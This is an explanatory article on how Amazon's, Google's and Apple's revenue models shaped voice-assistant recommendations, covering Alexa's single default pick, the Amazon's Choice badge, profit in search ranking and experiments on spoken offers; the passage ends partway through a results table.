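# How selling products shaped what Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri recommend

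## How did the makers of voice assistants expect to make money?

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests. The European Commission's *Final report* (2022) on internet-connected consumer devices named Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri as the leading voice assistants in the European Union. People talk to them through phones and smart speakers, which have an assistant built in. The best-known smart speaker is Amazon's Echo, on sale since 2014. The assistants play music, set timers, report the weather, control lights and order goods.

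Voice assistants are expensive to build. Companies that answered the Commission's questionnaires thought the cost of a new general-purpose assistant was almost prohibitive, and they expected no newcomers in the short term. For years, users paid nothing for the assistant and often very little for the speaker, so the makers had to earn the money back elsewhere. If a company earns money from what people do after they hear an answer, it has a financial interest in what the answer is.

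### One answer where a screen shows dozens

A smart speaker listens for a wake word like "Alexa" and sends a recording of what the user says next to the company's servers. Software there turns the sound into text, works out what kind of request it is, and passes it to a service that can handle it, such as a weather feed, a music library or a shop. A synthetic voice then reads out the reply.

When a customer asks a voice assistant to buy something, the shop runs a search much as it would for a typed query, but presents the results very differently. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, put 1,000 shopping queries to an Echo in India and ran each one on Amazon's desktop site at the same time. The site showed a ranked list, while Alexa usually described a single product, with its price, delivery date and a short justification such as "a top result". Alexa also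 put that product in the customer's cart, so the customer had only to say "order it now". The study tested the older Alexa, which followed fairly fixed scripts. Amazon announced its successor, Alexa+, in 2025 and built it on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

Amazon's annual report describes stores designed for "hundreds of millions of unique products" (Amazon, 2026), but products are hard to compare by voice. Shoppers can't glance back at earlier options as they could on a page, so they have to remember every price and feature. They also have little time to think. *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants* (Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer, 2025) puts the window for a reply at about eight seconds.

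Kurt Munz, a marketing researcher at Bocconi University, has run studies with Vicki Morwitz of Columbia on more than 4,000 people. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes one in which participants tried to reorder snack bars that had gone out of stock. The substitute bars were bigger and had better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it. People who heard it were significantly less likely to accept, apparently because they could not keep the old bar's details in mind while listening to the new one's. A follow-up test narrowed the gap by stating the comparison directly, with wording such as "10 more grams of protein than your previous choice". This is useful, but it also lets whoever writes the spoken offer decide which comparison the shopper hears.

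Reading out a longer list would not remove the problem. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on search by conversation, reports that listeners can still pick out relevant results, but doing so takes more mental effort, and they may favor the first and last items they hear. Designers who want a spoken exchange to be bearable therefore have good reason to offer one item and wait for a reply.

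The *default pick* is the one product an assistant offers first, which the user gets unless they ask for another. It may be an *organic result*, a search result whose position nobody paid for, or a *sponsored placement*, a position that a seller or brand has bought. Either kind may belong to a *private label*, a brand owned by the shop that sells it. When Dash and colleagues asked for a hiking backpack, Alexa put one from AmazonBasics, Amazon's own brand, in the cart. A spoken answer has room for only one of these products, whereas a web page can show them side by side and let shoppers scroll past any they distrust.

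### Three companies, three sources of income

Amazon earns money on purchases by selling goods itself, taking commissions and delivery fees from the outside merchants who sell on its site, and selling advertising. According to Amazon's *Segment Information*, advertising revenue includes the sponsored ads that sellers and suppliers buy. Digital Commerce 360 reported that in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon took in $68.5 billion from its online stores, $46.5 billion from services to outside sellers and $19.6 billion from advertising. An assistant that brought in more orders could increase all three kinds of revenue. But the proportions have shifted a great deal since the Echo's early years. Advertising brought Amazon $12.6 billion in 2019, and Amazon put it at over $70 billion for the twelve months to March 2026.

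Google's parent company, Alphabet, drew more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online ads, according to *Item 1A. Risk Factors* in its annual report. For Google, an assistant is mainly another place where people ask questions, and it keeps them from asking a competitor's assistant.

Apple sells the phones, watches and speakers that Siri runs on, and Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. Google also promoted voice shopping, but neither company depended on its assistant to sell everyday goods. Amazon came much closer to depending on Alexa for those sales.

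### The Echo and "downstream impact"

Amazon expected to make money when people used its Alexa devices, rather than when it sold them. The fullest account of this plan is Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents and former staff. It compares the plan to Gillette's practice of selling razors for next to nothing and making money on the blades. Dave Limp, who then ran the devices business, said in 2019, "We don't have to make money when we sell you the device."

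Amazon generally sold Echos and its other devices at or below what they cost to make, according to people who knew the business, and sometimes gave speakers away in promotions. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and its chief executive at the time, was asked about this in Congress in July 2020. According to the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, he denied that the Echo's list price was below cost but conceded that the device was often on promotion and that the promotional price might be. His account is compatible with the insiders' if most buyers waited for a sale. Representative Jamie Raskin, who was questioning him, replied that several other companies had complained of prices "way below cost" that made it nearly impossible to compete. Google was also discounting heavily, and one former member of the Echo team recalled colleagues wondering aloud whether they were in a race to the bottom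 with Google.

Amazon internally justified selling devices at a loss with a metric called *downstream impact*, an estimate of how much a customer spends with Amazon after buying a device. A team of economists developed it in 2011. It made sense for the Kindle e-reader, because people who buy a Kindle go on to buy ebooks for it, and leaving out those sales because the books division records them would understate the Kindle's value. The case was even clearer for Ring doorbells, since more than half of buyers took out a security subscription.

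The Echo had no such obvious refill. An invented example shows how much depended on the estimate of owners' extra spending. Suppose Amazon sells a speaker for $20 less than it costs to make, and the owner then spends an extra $30 a year at Amazon. At a profit margin of 5%, Amazon earns $1.50 a year from that spending. It would take about 13 years to earn back the $20, which is longer than the Echo has existed, even without counting the cost of the servers and staff that run the assistant.

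Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* cites a 2017 survey which found that American Alexa owners spent about $1,700 a year on Amazon, against about $1,300 for members of Prime, its paid membership scheme. If an analyst credits the whole $400 difference to the speaker and uses it in place of the $30, the same 5% margin yields $20 a year and the speaker pays for itself in twelve months. But people who already buy a lot from Amazon are also likely to own an Echo. They would have spent much of that $400 anyway, and the survey cannot show how much. Amazon's economists may well have tried to work this out, but their method is not public.

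Former employees described the metric as an estimate with a wide range, and said the devices team claimed the top end when it pitched to senior management. They also described double counting. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick (Amazon's gadget for streaming television) and then joined Prime, both teams could claim a share of the same subscription. The Echo team also claimed some of the revenue from Amazon's music service and from shopping, although former Alexa shopping employees told the Journal that voice orders contributed nothing meaningful. "Basically DSI was the golden thing that kept us all afloat," said one former Echo employee, using the metric's internal abbreviation.

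Downstream impact is still a reasonable idea. A shop that judged every product by its own profit alone would never run a loss leader. The weakness was that a team that needed a high number could choose it from a range and faced no consequences if it turned out wrong.

### What owners did with the speaker

Alexa users set timers, checked the weather and played music. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior Amazon employee told The Wall Street Journal.

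The figure people usually quote for voice shopping comes from Anand (2018), *The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype*, a report for the technology news site The Information. Two people briefed on Amazon's internal figures told her that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought something by voice so far that year. One of them added that about 90% of those buyers had not tried it again. The report appeared on 6 August, so the 2% covers roughly seven months, though it is sometimes misquoted as the share of owners who had ever bought by voice.

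Amazon disputed the numbers when Quartz asked, but gave none of its own. It told Anand that "millions of customers use Alexa to shop". With about 50 million devices sold, 2% comes to only around one million buyers. But Anand's sources also said that 20% of owners had used Alexa's shopping features more broadly, for example to ask about deals or where a parcel was. If "shop" includes such questions, there were millions of shoppers. Amazon's statement in 2024 that more than half of Echo owners had used it to shop is open to the same doubt, because the company would not say how much they bought or how often.

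Surveys from the same period gave far higher figures. Voicebot.ai, a research firm, found in June 2018 that 26% of American smart speaker owners had ever made a purchase by voice. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* cites a poll by NPR and Edison Research that put the share above 70% for the previous three months alone. Part of the gap arises because Voicebot.ai asked about any past purchase, while Anand's figure covers only that year. This can't explain the NPR figure, which is about 35 times higher than Anand's despite covering a shorter period. If the two sources described the internal order records correctly, those records deserve more weight than people's memories of what they bought. A 2020 survey by eMarketer and Bizrate Insights also found little voice shopping, with 2% of respondents doing it regularly and 63% having no interest in it.

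Amazon's figures for voice shopping were less impressive than they sounded. *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season* (Reisinger, 2018) reported the company's claim that voice orders had tripled from the previous holiday season, but Amazon gave no starting figure, so the total could still have been small. Amazon also said that on Prime Day in 2016, members bought one Alexa-only deal per second by voice. That makes about 86,000 orders over 24 hours, a small number for one of the largest retailers in the world, even with special discounts for using Alexa.

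Voice shopping attracted few buyers because speech is a poor way to present the reviews and alternatives that people want when they choose a camera or a book. Those who did buy mostly ordered paper towels, detergent and other staples, which they hardly needed to compare. *Not-so Easy Listening*, a paper by Munz and Morwitz that reports fifteen experiments on voice shopping, found that people who hear their options choose the recommended item more often than people who read them, but also put off choosing more often. A single spoken answer therefore gives the company behind the assistant unusual influence over what people buy, but makes them less likely to buy anything.

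### The bill

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to the internal documents, including over $5 billion in 2018 and over $6 billion in 2019. Besides the Echo, the business made Kindles, Fire TV sticks, Ring doorbells and a home robot called Astro, which cost more than $1 billion to develop. Kindle and Ring were profitable, so the other products must have lost more than the total, but nobody outside Amazon can say how much of that was Alexa. Estimates for 2022 are even less certain. Fortune (2024) cited a reported loss of $5 billion for the Alexa division, while McGraw Hill's *Amazon’s Echo Fails to Live up to Expectations* (2022) relays employees' claims that Alexa alone might lose as much as $10 billion that year.

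Voice shopping probably could not have covered sums like these even if it had caught on. In December 2017 analysts at RBC Capital Markets estimated that Alexa might bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year from voice shopping by 2020. At the 5% margin from the invented example, even the higher figure would yield a profit of only $300 million, about a twentieth of what the devices business lost in 2019. Only Prime memberships, music subscriptions or some other more profitable kind of income could have closed the gap.

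Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive in 2021, reviewed the profitability of Amazon's businesses and soon focused on devices. He often asked managers to show him a path to profit that didn't rely on downstream impact. In October 2022 Amazon dropped Glow, a video-calling device barely a year old. Jassy had wanted it to be profitable before counting any downstream revenue. The next month, Amazon was planning roughly 10,000 corporate layoffs, with devices hit hardest, according to *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (Carpenter, 2022) in Fortune.

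Once Jassy had set the old estimate aside, Alexa had to bring in revenue that Amazon could measure, and it had few ways to do so. Raising the price of the speaker would have meant losing ground to Google. A team under the vice president Heather Zorn began building a subscription version, known internally as "Remarkable Alexa", but some of its members doubted that customers would pay for another subscription. Unnamed employees told Reuters that managers nonetheless called 2024 a "must win" year for Alexa.

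Amazon's advertising revenue had reached $31.2 billion in 2021, two and a half times the 2019 figure, and Carpenter named more ads on Alexa as one of the few remaining ways to make money from it. Amazon doesn't have to store or deliver anything to run a sponsored placement, so it can expect to keep far more of a dollar spent on advertising than of a dollar spent on detergent. But it had already tried playing ads through the speakers and had cut back because they bothered people.

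## How did Alexa choose the one product it offered?

Amazon never published the full rules for how the original Alexa picked a product. Reporters, academics and members of Congress worked out some of them from Amazon's answers to their questions and by asking an Echo for things and noting what it offered. Most of their evidence dates from 2018 to 2022, so it concerns the older, scripted Alexa, not Alexa+.

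### From the request to the cart

Alexa gave priority to what the customer had bought before. In August 2019, BuzzFeed News' *These Senators Want Jeff Bezos To Explain* reported that Alexa fell back on products with the Amazon's Choice badge when a customer had no earlier purchase in the category. So someone who had already ordered dish soap would normally be offered the same soap again. Dash and colleagues also recorded Alexa explaining some picks as "based on order history", though they link this explanation to earlier searches that used the same words, a narrower test than an earlier purchase in the category.

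An Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that customers could also name a brand. Amazon explained in its *Responses to Questions for the Record following the July 16, 2019, Hearing* (2019), written for a House antitrust subcommittee, that its store search compares the words of a query with product titles and descriptions. A request for "Duracell batteries" would therefore bring up listings with Duracell in the title. Alexa very likely passed spoken requests to the same search, but Amazon did not say so explicitly.

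Most of the requests in the Indian experiment named no brand, which left the most choice to Alexa. A computer-generated voice said "buy me a" and the name of a product to an Echo Dot linked to a single Prime account. Alexa introduced its pick as "Amazon's Choice" for 662 of the 1,000 requests and as "a top result" for another 251. For the remaining 87 it gave other reasons, such as "the best selling option" or "closest I can find". Alexa therefore seems to have looked for a product with the Amazon's Choice badge and used a top result if it found none, though the researchers could observe only the outcome. Alexa would probably have cited "order history" far more often to a family that had shopped at Amazon for years than it did with the research account.

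In one of the recorded exchanges, the voice asked for a hiking backpack, and Alexa replied that Amazon's Choice was a green, 75-liter AmazonBasics pack with an internal frame and a rain cover. It gave the price, 2,824 rupees, and a delivery date. It then said that it had put the pack in the cart, "where you can review product and seller details before checkout", and that the customer could buy it by saying "order it now".

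In the other exchange, the voice asked for a twelve-pack of AAA batteries. Alexa offered "a top result", a Duracell Ultra pack with a storage box, for 550 rupees. This time it gave no delivery date and referred the customer to Amazon for the details, but it still put the batteries in the cart. Neither reply included a customer rating.

Alexa added its pick to the customer's cart, which made the product easy to buy but did not charge the customer for it. Amazon told Congress that most shopping requests to Alexa produced suggestions that customers could review later on a phone or computer. But a customer who had asked for a backpack would find only one in the cart, and would have to run a new search to see others.

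Alexa also had to choose a seller, since several merchants may offer the same item. On its website, Amazon highlights one "Featured Offer" for each product, and it told Congress that it considers price, delivery speed, Prime eligibility and the seller's record when choosing it. Alexa probably used the same offer, although Amazon did not confirm this in its answers.

### A badge made for a speaker without a screen

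Amazon launched the Amazon's Choice badge in 2015 so people could shop through the Echo, which had no screen at the time. This history comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Shane Shifflett and colleagues, which Low (2019) reprinted in *Why 'Amazon's Choice' Isn't the Endorsement It Seems To Be*. Amazon's algorithm assigned the badge to products for particular keywords. When a customer said "toothpaste", Alexa could add the product that held the badge for that word to the cart.

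Amazon later added the badge to its website, where it marks one result among many. How-To Geek found that small changes in the search affected which product had the badge. One acoustic guitar had it in a search for "guitar", and a different one had it in a search for "acoustic guitar". A lemon-scented Meyer's dish soap had the badge in a general search for dish soap but lost it when the search included the brand name.

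A shopper's wording could therefore decide what Alexa offered. How-To Geek found that the badge for "batteries" belonged to AmazonBasics, but the request in India for a twelve-pack of AAA batteries brought up Duracell. Perhaps no product held the badge for such a specific phrase. This is a guess, because the searches took place in different countries and probably in different years.

A former executive told the Journal that Amazon picked the word "Choice" because "Amazon Recommends" would have implied more backing. The executive said the company wanted to suggest high quality but "not something that we endorse". But in 2019 an Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that "Amazon's Choice is just our recommendation".

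Some shoppers thought the badge meant even more. The British consumer group Which? (2020) surveyed recent Amazon customers who had noticed the badge and found that 44% believed Amazon had checked the product's quality and 35% believed it had checked the product's safety.

The badge was also far more common than its name implies. Between August and December 2019, the Journal's reporters examined 54,400 listings, mostly top listings in ten popular categories, and found the badge on 27,100 of them. Each badge applied only to a particular search, and shoppers can search for the same product in many ways. On a web page, they could hover over the badge to see which search it was for, but on an Echo they heard only that the product was "Amazon's Choice".

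### What Amazon disclosed about the badge

Amazon's standard description was "highly rated, well-priced products available to ship immediately". It is easy to check whether an item can ship immediately, but the other two conditions are harder to check because Amazon left out how high a rating had to be and which products it compared when it judged a price.

In 2018 Amazon began to show three reasons for the Amazon's Choice badge on some product pages. In the app, the reasons were behind a link labeled "Why we love this product", according to Fox Business' *Amazon Reveals Some of Its "Amazon Choice" Selection Secrets*. Reviewed's *Amazon finally explains how it picks its Amazon's Choice products* looked at the reasons given for a $65 Hamilton Beach toaster oven. Customers returned it 34% less often than similar products, and it was popular with people who searched for "best toaster oven".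 A very similar Black & Decker model was the category's best seller and cost $29.99 on sale, so the badge had not simply gone to the cheapest or best-selling product.

GeekWire inferred from pages like this one that Amazon gave weight to an average rating of at least four stars, a low return rate, popularity in search and eligibility for Prime. The Indian data fit the first factor, since all 662 Amazon's Choice products that Alexa picked there had at least four stars. But many products meet that minimum, and Amazon did not disclose how it weighed the other factors against one another.

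Amazon had a legitimate reason for secrecy, because sellers were already manipulating the badge. Some sent shoppers links containing a chosen search phrase, and sometimes refunded the purchase, so that Amazon's algorithm would register the product as popular for that phrase. The Journal's reporters found signs of manipulation in nearly 1,600, or about 6%, of the badged listings. The keywords in these listings were extremely specific, misspelled or borrowed from other brands.

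Misspelled keywords would have done little to influence Alexa's pick, because Alexa turned speech into text itself, but false popularity and paid reviews could have affected a spoken pick as much as an on-screen one. In 2021, a marketing executive at the software firm Seller Labs told Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* that the badge had been "easier to game two years ago" and had lost some of its value to brands.

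### The senators' letter

In June 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that the Amazon's Choice badge appeared on defective products and on listings with manipulated reviews. One was an infant thermometer that, according to reviewers, gave inaccurate readings. In August, Senators Bob Menendez of New Jersey and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Jeff Bezos. They asked whether an algorithm assigned the badge and whether employees checked its results, what "highly rated" and "well-priced" meant, whether sellers could apply or pay for the badge, and whether it varied with a buyer's history. The Lakewood Scoop printed the letter in full in *Menendez, Blumenthal Want to Know What "Amazon's Choice" Badge Really Means*.

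The senators cited a study by OC&C Strategy Consultants, which found that products' sales tripled after they gained the badge and fell by 30% when they lost it. Morris (2019), in *Ever Wonder How a Product Becomes ‘Amazon’s Choice’?*, wrote that sales were "as much as 300% higher" after products gained the badge. That would mean four times the original sales, whereas tripling is an increase of 200%.

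Even on the lower reading, the increase is hard to attribute to the badge alone. Suppose a product sells 100 units a week and rises to 300 with the badge. If the badge caused the whole increase, losing it should bring sales back to about 100, a fall of two-thirds, but a 30% fall leaves them at 210. Some of the new customers may have kept buying it, or the product may have earned the badge because its sales were already rising quickly.

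Other estimates were much smaller. One Amazon seller told the Journal that the badge quickly increased sales by at least 25%. In a sales presentation to suppliers, Amazon used an example in which an electronics product sold 10% more units over a quarter.

BuzzFeed News attributed part of the tripling to orders through Alexa. But so few Alexa owners bought anything by voice that nearly all of the gain must have come from people looking at a screen. Amazon had created the badge for the Echo, but sellers wanted it for the website.

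Amazon's first response, a statement to GeekWire, described its efforts against fake reviews but did not explain the badge. In September an Amazon executive wrote to the senators that the company used "tools, including algorithms". A spokeswoman later cited popularity, availability, customer reviews, pricing and "other factors" to the Journal, but declined to discuss the algorithms. Former executives told the paper that algorithms made most of the decisions. Amazon had also told BuzzFeed News that both people and algorithms checked the quality of the picks, but it is not known how often people overruled the algorithms.

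### An offer to bid for the badge

An Amazon representative told How-To Geek that "companies cannot pay to have their product listed as Amazon's Choice". But in the same week as the senators' letter, Digiday's *Amazon offered vendors ‘Amazon’s Choice’ labels in return for ad spending* described a 2017 Amazon presentation that invited vendors to bid for the badge in one product category. The offer was open only to vendors, which are brands that sell their goods to Amazon wholesale, and not to merchants who sell on its site.

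Bidders had to keep the product in stock for a year, hold a rating above four stars and meet technical requirements. Amazon would then consider, among other things, growth in its own margin, promotions and extra spending on Amazon ads. In one email, an Amazon manager advised a brand to cut its price by $30 to win. Amazon offered bidders help in return, including email promotions and credits for a program that gives customers products to review.

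Amazon denied ever offering such a program. But Digiday's reporters had seen the presentation, and their sources included someone who had received the pitch, so at least some Amazon staff probably made the offer. It is unclear whether any supplier accepted, and one source thought the offer had lasted only a few months. An agency source said that Amazon had since withdrawn it and assigned the badge by algorithm alone. The representative's statement to How-To Geek may therefore have been true when she made it.

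The minimum rating would have kept out the worst products, so a customer would probably not have got a bad blender. But the bids would have decided which of several acceptable blenders won, and a customer who heard "Amazon's Choice" from an Echo would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Did profit enter the search ranking?

When no product held the badge, Alexa offered "a top result", so the ranking of Amazon's ordinary search results also mattered. The House subcommittee asked Amazon to identify every factor in that ranking. Amazon replied that it considered "many factors", including how often customers bought an item, its title, price and description, and whether it was available. It denied that the algorithm considered whether a merchant bought ads or paid for Amazon's warehousing and delivery service, or whether the item was an Amazon private-label product.

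A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019) had reported that Amazon's retail executives wanted search to favor products with a high "contribution profit", a factor absent from that reply. Contribution profit is what Amazon keeps from a sale after costs such as shipping and advertising. The search team objected that this broke the company's rule of putting the customer first. Amazon's lawyers rejected a plan to add profit to the algorithm directly, citing the €2.42 billion fine that European regulators had imposed on Google in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results.

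According to people who worked on the project, Amazon then found an indirect way to make its search algorithm account for profit. The algorithm weighs more than 100 variables, such as shipping speed and recent sales. Before engineers add a variable, they test it for weeks on a sample of shoppers and compare the results with a control group's. They had long judged these tests by measures like the number of units sold. In late 2018 they began to judge them by contribution profit as well, and a review committee sent some engineers back when a proposed variable lowered it.

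This kind of test, repeated often enough, can tilt a ranking toward profitable goods without any variable called "profit", so an outsider who read the list of variables might notice nothing unusual. Suppose engineers propose two changes that would each raise sales by 1%, but one raises Amazon's profit per order and the other reduces it. If the committee usually accepts changes like the first and sends back changes like the second, after a few dozen rounds the ranking will favor goods that earn Amazon more. One person involved called the resulting variables "proxies" for profit and acknowledged that they might also be good for customers.

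Amazon answered that it had "not changed the criteria we use to rank search results to include profitability", but acknowledged that it looked at long-term profitability when it tested new features. Its spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that profitability was "just one metric and not in any way a key driver" of what customers saw. Amazon cited as an example a recent change that made items with same-day delivery easier to find even though it reduced profit.

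The two accounts can both be true. Amazon denied making profit a ranking criterion, while the Journal's sources said the company considered profit when choosing its criteria. The accounts differ on how much profit mattered, and the sources did not know how far the change had helped Amazon's own brands. In March 2022 the House Judiciary Committee asked the Justice Department to investigate Amazon's statements about those brands, which appeared to the committee to be false and misleading, according to The Markup's *House Antitrust Committee Accuses Amazon of Lying to Congress* (2022).

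None of this proves that profit influenced Alexa. The Journal's account concerned the website, and Alexa's pick matched the top organic result for only about a third of the Indian requests. Amazon must have applied some further rule to spoken requests, but it has not said what. Popularity, ratings, price and availability are on record as factors in the badge, and Amazon confirmed most of them for search as well. It is plausible that the profit tests also changed what an Echo offered, but this remains an inference.

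Amazon treats past purchases as a sign of what customers want, but the Amazon's Choice badge also increases purchases, and Alexa put the badged product straight into the cart. A product that outsold its competitors early on could therefore keep outselling them partly because Amazon kept offering it.

### Products recommended by outside apps

Some recommendations came from outside developers instead of Alexa's own search. Developers could write apps for Alexa, which Amazon calls skills, and choose physical products from Amazon's shop for a skill to suggest. In *Design the Product Recommendation*, Amazon told developers to pick items relevant to the skill and to use a "soft sell". A yoga skill, for instance, should finish the session before mentioning a mat. If the customer declined, the skill should wait a day before suggesting something else, and longer after a second refusal.

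Amazon's main example is a quiz called Quick Trivia. Near the end of a game, the skill tells the player about a Quick Trivia board game and asks whether they would like to learn how to buy it. If the player agrees, the skill hands over to Alexa's shopping software, so the developer never handles the payment. The software describes the product, gives the total price and asks for confirmation. Once the player has ordered or declined, control returns to the quiz.

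Developers could earn a commission on these sales by joining a program called Amazon Associates on Alexa. A skill in the program had to state that it "earns from qualifying purchases that you make while using this skill". If the skill spoke its recommendation, it also had to speak the disclosure, as close as possible to the offer. A notice on the skill's information page was not enough. Developers outside the program could recommend products but earned no commission, so some of Amazon's sample dialogues leave out the disclosure.

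In these samples, Alexa asks whether the customer wants the product in the cart before adding it. In the exchanges that Dash and colleagues recorded in India, Alexa added the backpack and the batteries first and told the customer afterwards. It also didn't tell the customer that Amazon would earn money from the order, although Amazon required a similar notice from a quiz developer who earned commission.

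## Did shoppers take Alexa's pick, and was it a good one?

Alexa put its pick straight into the cart, but this could only hurt customers if they bought the product and Amazon sold something that would have suited them better. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately. Marketing scholars have run experiments on whether people accept products offered by voice, and Dash and colleagues checked whether Alexa's offers in India were good. Apart from a few figures Amazon has published about Alexa+, the evidence on Alexa concerns the older version or apps that imitated it.

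### Buying batteries from an Echo

*The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping* (Mari and Algesheimer, 2021) describes an experiment in which students in Zurich bought a pack of four AA batteries through an Echo. They spoke to it over a video call after the researcher left the room. The Echo ran an app called Swiss Shopping, which copied the flow and tone of Amazon's shopping dialogue. It offered one pack at a time, and students said "yes" to buy it or "no" to hear another.

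The app offered 35 brands in random order, each at a random price between 4.95 and 6.95 Swiss francs. Every pack had the same description, "high-performance batteries", so students could judge the packs only by brand and price.

Of the 180 students in the analysis, 60% bought the first brand they heard and 83% bought one of the first three. The order was random, so the first brand was on average no better than the last. If every student had listened to all 35 battery offers and bought a favorite, about 3% would have bought the first one. Nobody would listen to that many, but the comparison gives an idea of how much being first raised a brand's chances of being bought.

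Taking the first pack was reasonable. Prices rose in steps of half a franc, so a student who heard the middle price, 5.95 francs, had a two-in-five chance that the next pack would be cheaper. Even if the student could have heard both prices and then bought the cheaper pack, asking for a second would have saved only 0.30 francs on average. The student also had little reason to expect the next brand's batteries to be better.

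The students may not have cared about the price. They received a flat $16 for taking part and could collect the batteries afterwards, so a cheaper pack apparently left them no better off. The average price they heard had no measurable effect on how many offers they listened to, as you would expect if they weren't spending their own money. We therefore can't assume that 60% of shoppers would accept the first camera Alexa offered if they were paying for it themselves.

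Mari and Algesheimer were mainly interested in trust. They predicted that students who trusted the assistant more would accept its first offer more often. Before shopping, a third of the students read a made-up consumer report that praised voice assistants as shopping helpers, a third read one that criticized them, and a third read nothing. Of the students who read the praise, 60% accepted the first offer, compared with 47% of those who read the criticism. The students who read nothing accepted it most often, at 73%, although their trust in voice assistants was between that of the other two groups.

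The researchers counted this as support for their prediction, but the support is weak. Each group had 60 students, so the difference between the two reports was 36 people against 28, which could easily be chance. The difference between reading the criticism and reading nothing is much less likely to be chance. Mari and Algesheimer suggest that students without a report took a "yeah, whatever" attitude to a dull purchase. Reading any report on an assistant's competence and honesty, even a flattering one, may also make people think a little harder about its offers. Ordinary customers don't read a report before they order batteries, so they may be closer to the 73% than to the 60%.

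### What happened when the researchers chose the first offer

In their later experiment with 484 participants, Mari and colleagues made the first offer either Duracell or Amazon Basics, at either 4.95 or 6.95 francs. After that, the app went back to random brands and prices. Half the participants (243) took the first offer.

Participants who first heard the high price were more likely to end up paying it. That price, 6.95 francs, was 40% more than the 4.95 francs for a pack with the same description. This result is the most direct sign in either experiment that a default pick can cost shoppers money. But these participants also received a flat payment and could keep the batteries, so the experiment probably exaggerates how willing people would be to spend an extra two francs of their own money.

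People who stopped at the first offer were more satisfied with their decision than people who asked for more, and more willing to let the assistant choose for them in future. The experiment can't establish that less choice makes customers happier, because participants decided for themselves how many offers to hear. Someone who is hard to please will probably listen to more offers and also be less satisfied at the end, whatever the app does. The relationship was also weak: each extra offer went with a drop of about 0.07 points on a seven-point scale.

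Satisfaction has another problem as a measure of whether the pick was good. Participants rated their decision right after making it, and those who accepted the first offer had heard nothing to compare it with, so they could be satisfied even if a better or cheaper product existed.

Both experiments also left out the option of not shopping by voice, even though few Alexa customers placed orders that way. The researchers told participants to buy batteries, whereas customers at home could stop using Alexa. Most participants had also rarely or never used a voice assistant at home. The 50% and 60% figures therefore describe what people choose once they have agreed to buy by voice, and they can't be applied to all Echo owners.

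Purchase records from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer behind the Tmall Genie smart speaker, suggest that a voice assistant can affect spending outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Voice AI on Digital Commerce* reports that the average customer's weekly spending on Alibaba rose by 16.6% within four months of starting to use the speaker. The figure covers spending on the whole platform, so it is closer to Amazon's downstream impact than to a rate of accepted offers. People may also buy a speaker when they are about to spend more anyway, for instance after moving house.

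### Why a spoken recommendation is harder to refuse

The battery experiments can't show how much the voice itself contributed, because shoppers might accept the first offer from a screen just as readily. Shwetha Mariadassou, Chris Bechler and Jonathan Levav at Stanford tested the effect of voice directly (Reese, 2023). In five online experiments with 6,103 adults, they found that people followed a recommendation more often when they heard it than when they read it. This was true of both human and automated voices, and of both real and hypothetical choices.

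In one experiment from *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, an early poster by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019), 724 people chose among three options, one of which was recommended. People were more likely to follow a spoken recommendation than a handwritten one (regression coefficient 1.103). If this was a logistic regression, the usual method for such choices, hearing the recommendation roughly tripled the odds of following it. For example, if half the readers had followed it, three-quarters of the listeners would have.

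Munz notes that a human voice can carry warmth and urgency that text can't. Warmth probably isn't the main reason, since participants in Mariadassou and colleagues' experiment thought the spoken recommenders seemed less human than the handwritten ones. Mariadassou and colleagues suggest that speech creates a sense of urgency because it disappears as soon as it is over, which makes people want to decide. In *Not-so Easy Listening*, Munz and Morwitz put more weight on how hard it is to compare options by ear.

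Both explanations may be right, but they suggest different remedies. If people feel rushed, an assistant could give them more time to answer and offer to repeat the details. If they can't compare, more time will help less than a plain statement of how the products differ, like the one that narrowed the gap in the snack bar experiment. Listeners in that experiment also turned down the better bar more often than readers did, so it would be wrong to assume that listeners accept everything.

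The Stanford participants could choose from three options, whereas Alexa usually described only one. Its customers had to ask for an alternative, which probably made them even more likely to take the first offer.

### What Amazon has reported about Alexa+

When Amazon extended Alexa+ to all compatible Fire TV devices in the United States in August 2026, it said customers were picking the assistant's top recommendation "over 40% more" than with the original Alexa. Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*, notes that this is a relative change and that Amazon gave no starting rate, time period or method. The increase could be, for example, from 20 searches in every 100 to more than 28, or from 50 to more than 70.

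The figure covers films and television shows, which many viewers have already paid for through a subscription and can turn off if they dislike them. Amazon says the recommendations have improved. That may well explain the increase, since Alexa+ can handle a request like "something newer", while the old version mostly needed a title. But the percentage would also rise if viewers had stopped looking past the first suggestion.

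Amazon has published one comparable figure for shopping. It says that when customers explore items with Alexa+, they make three times as many purchases on the device as they did with the classic Alexa. Very few people bought anything through the old assistant, so three times as many purchases could still be a small number. Neither figure measures whether customers got something better than they would have found on their own.

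### How Alexa's picks compared with the website

The Indian audit is the most complete public test of the older Alexa's picks. Dash and colleagues expanded the 100 most searched keywords on Amazon to 1,000 queries, using product pages and Amazon's auto-complete suggestions. They used the same account and delivery address for the Echo and the desktop site, and excluded sponsored placements from the desktop ranking.

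For 68% of the queries, Amazon's desktop site ranked at least one product above the one Alexa put in the cart. That share depended heavily on the reason Alexa gave for its pick.

| Reason Alexa gave | Queries | Pick was first on the website | Pick was in the first five | Pick was missing from the first page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazon's Choice" | 662 | 39% | 74% | 8% |
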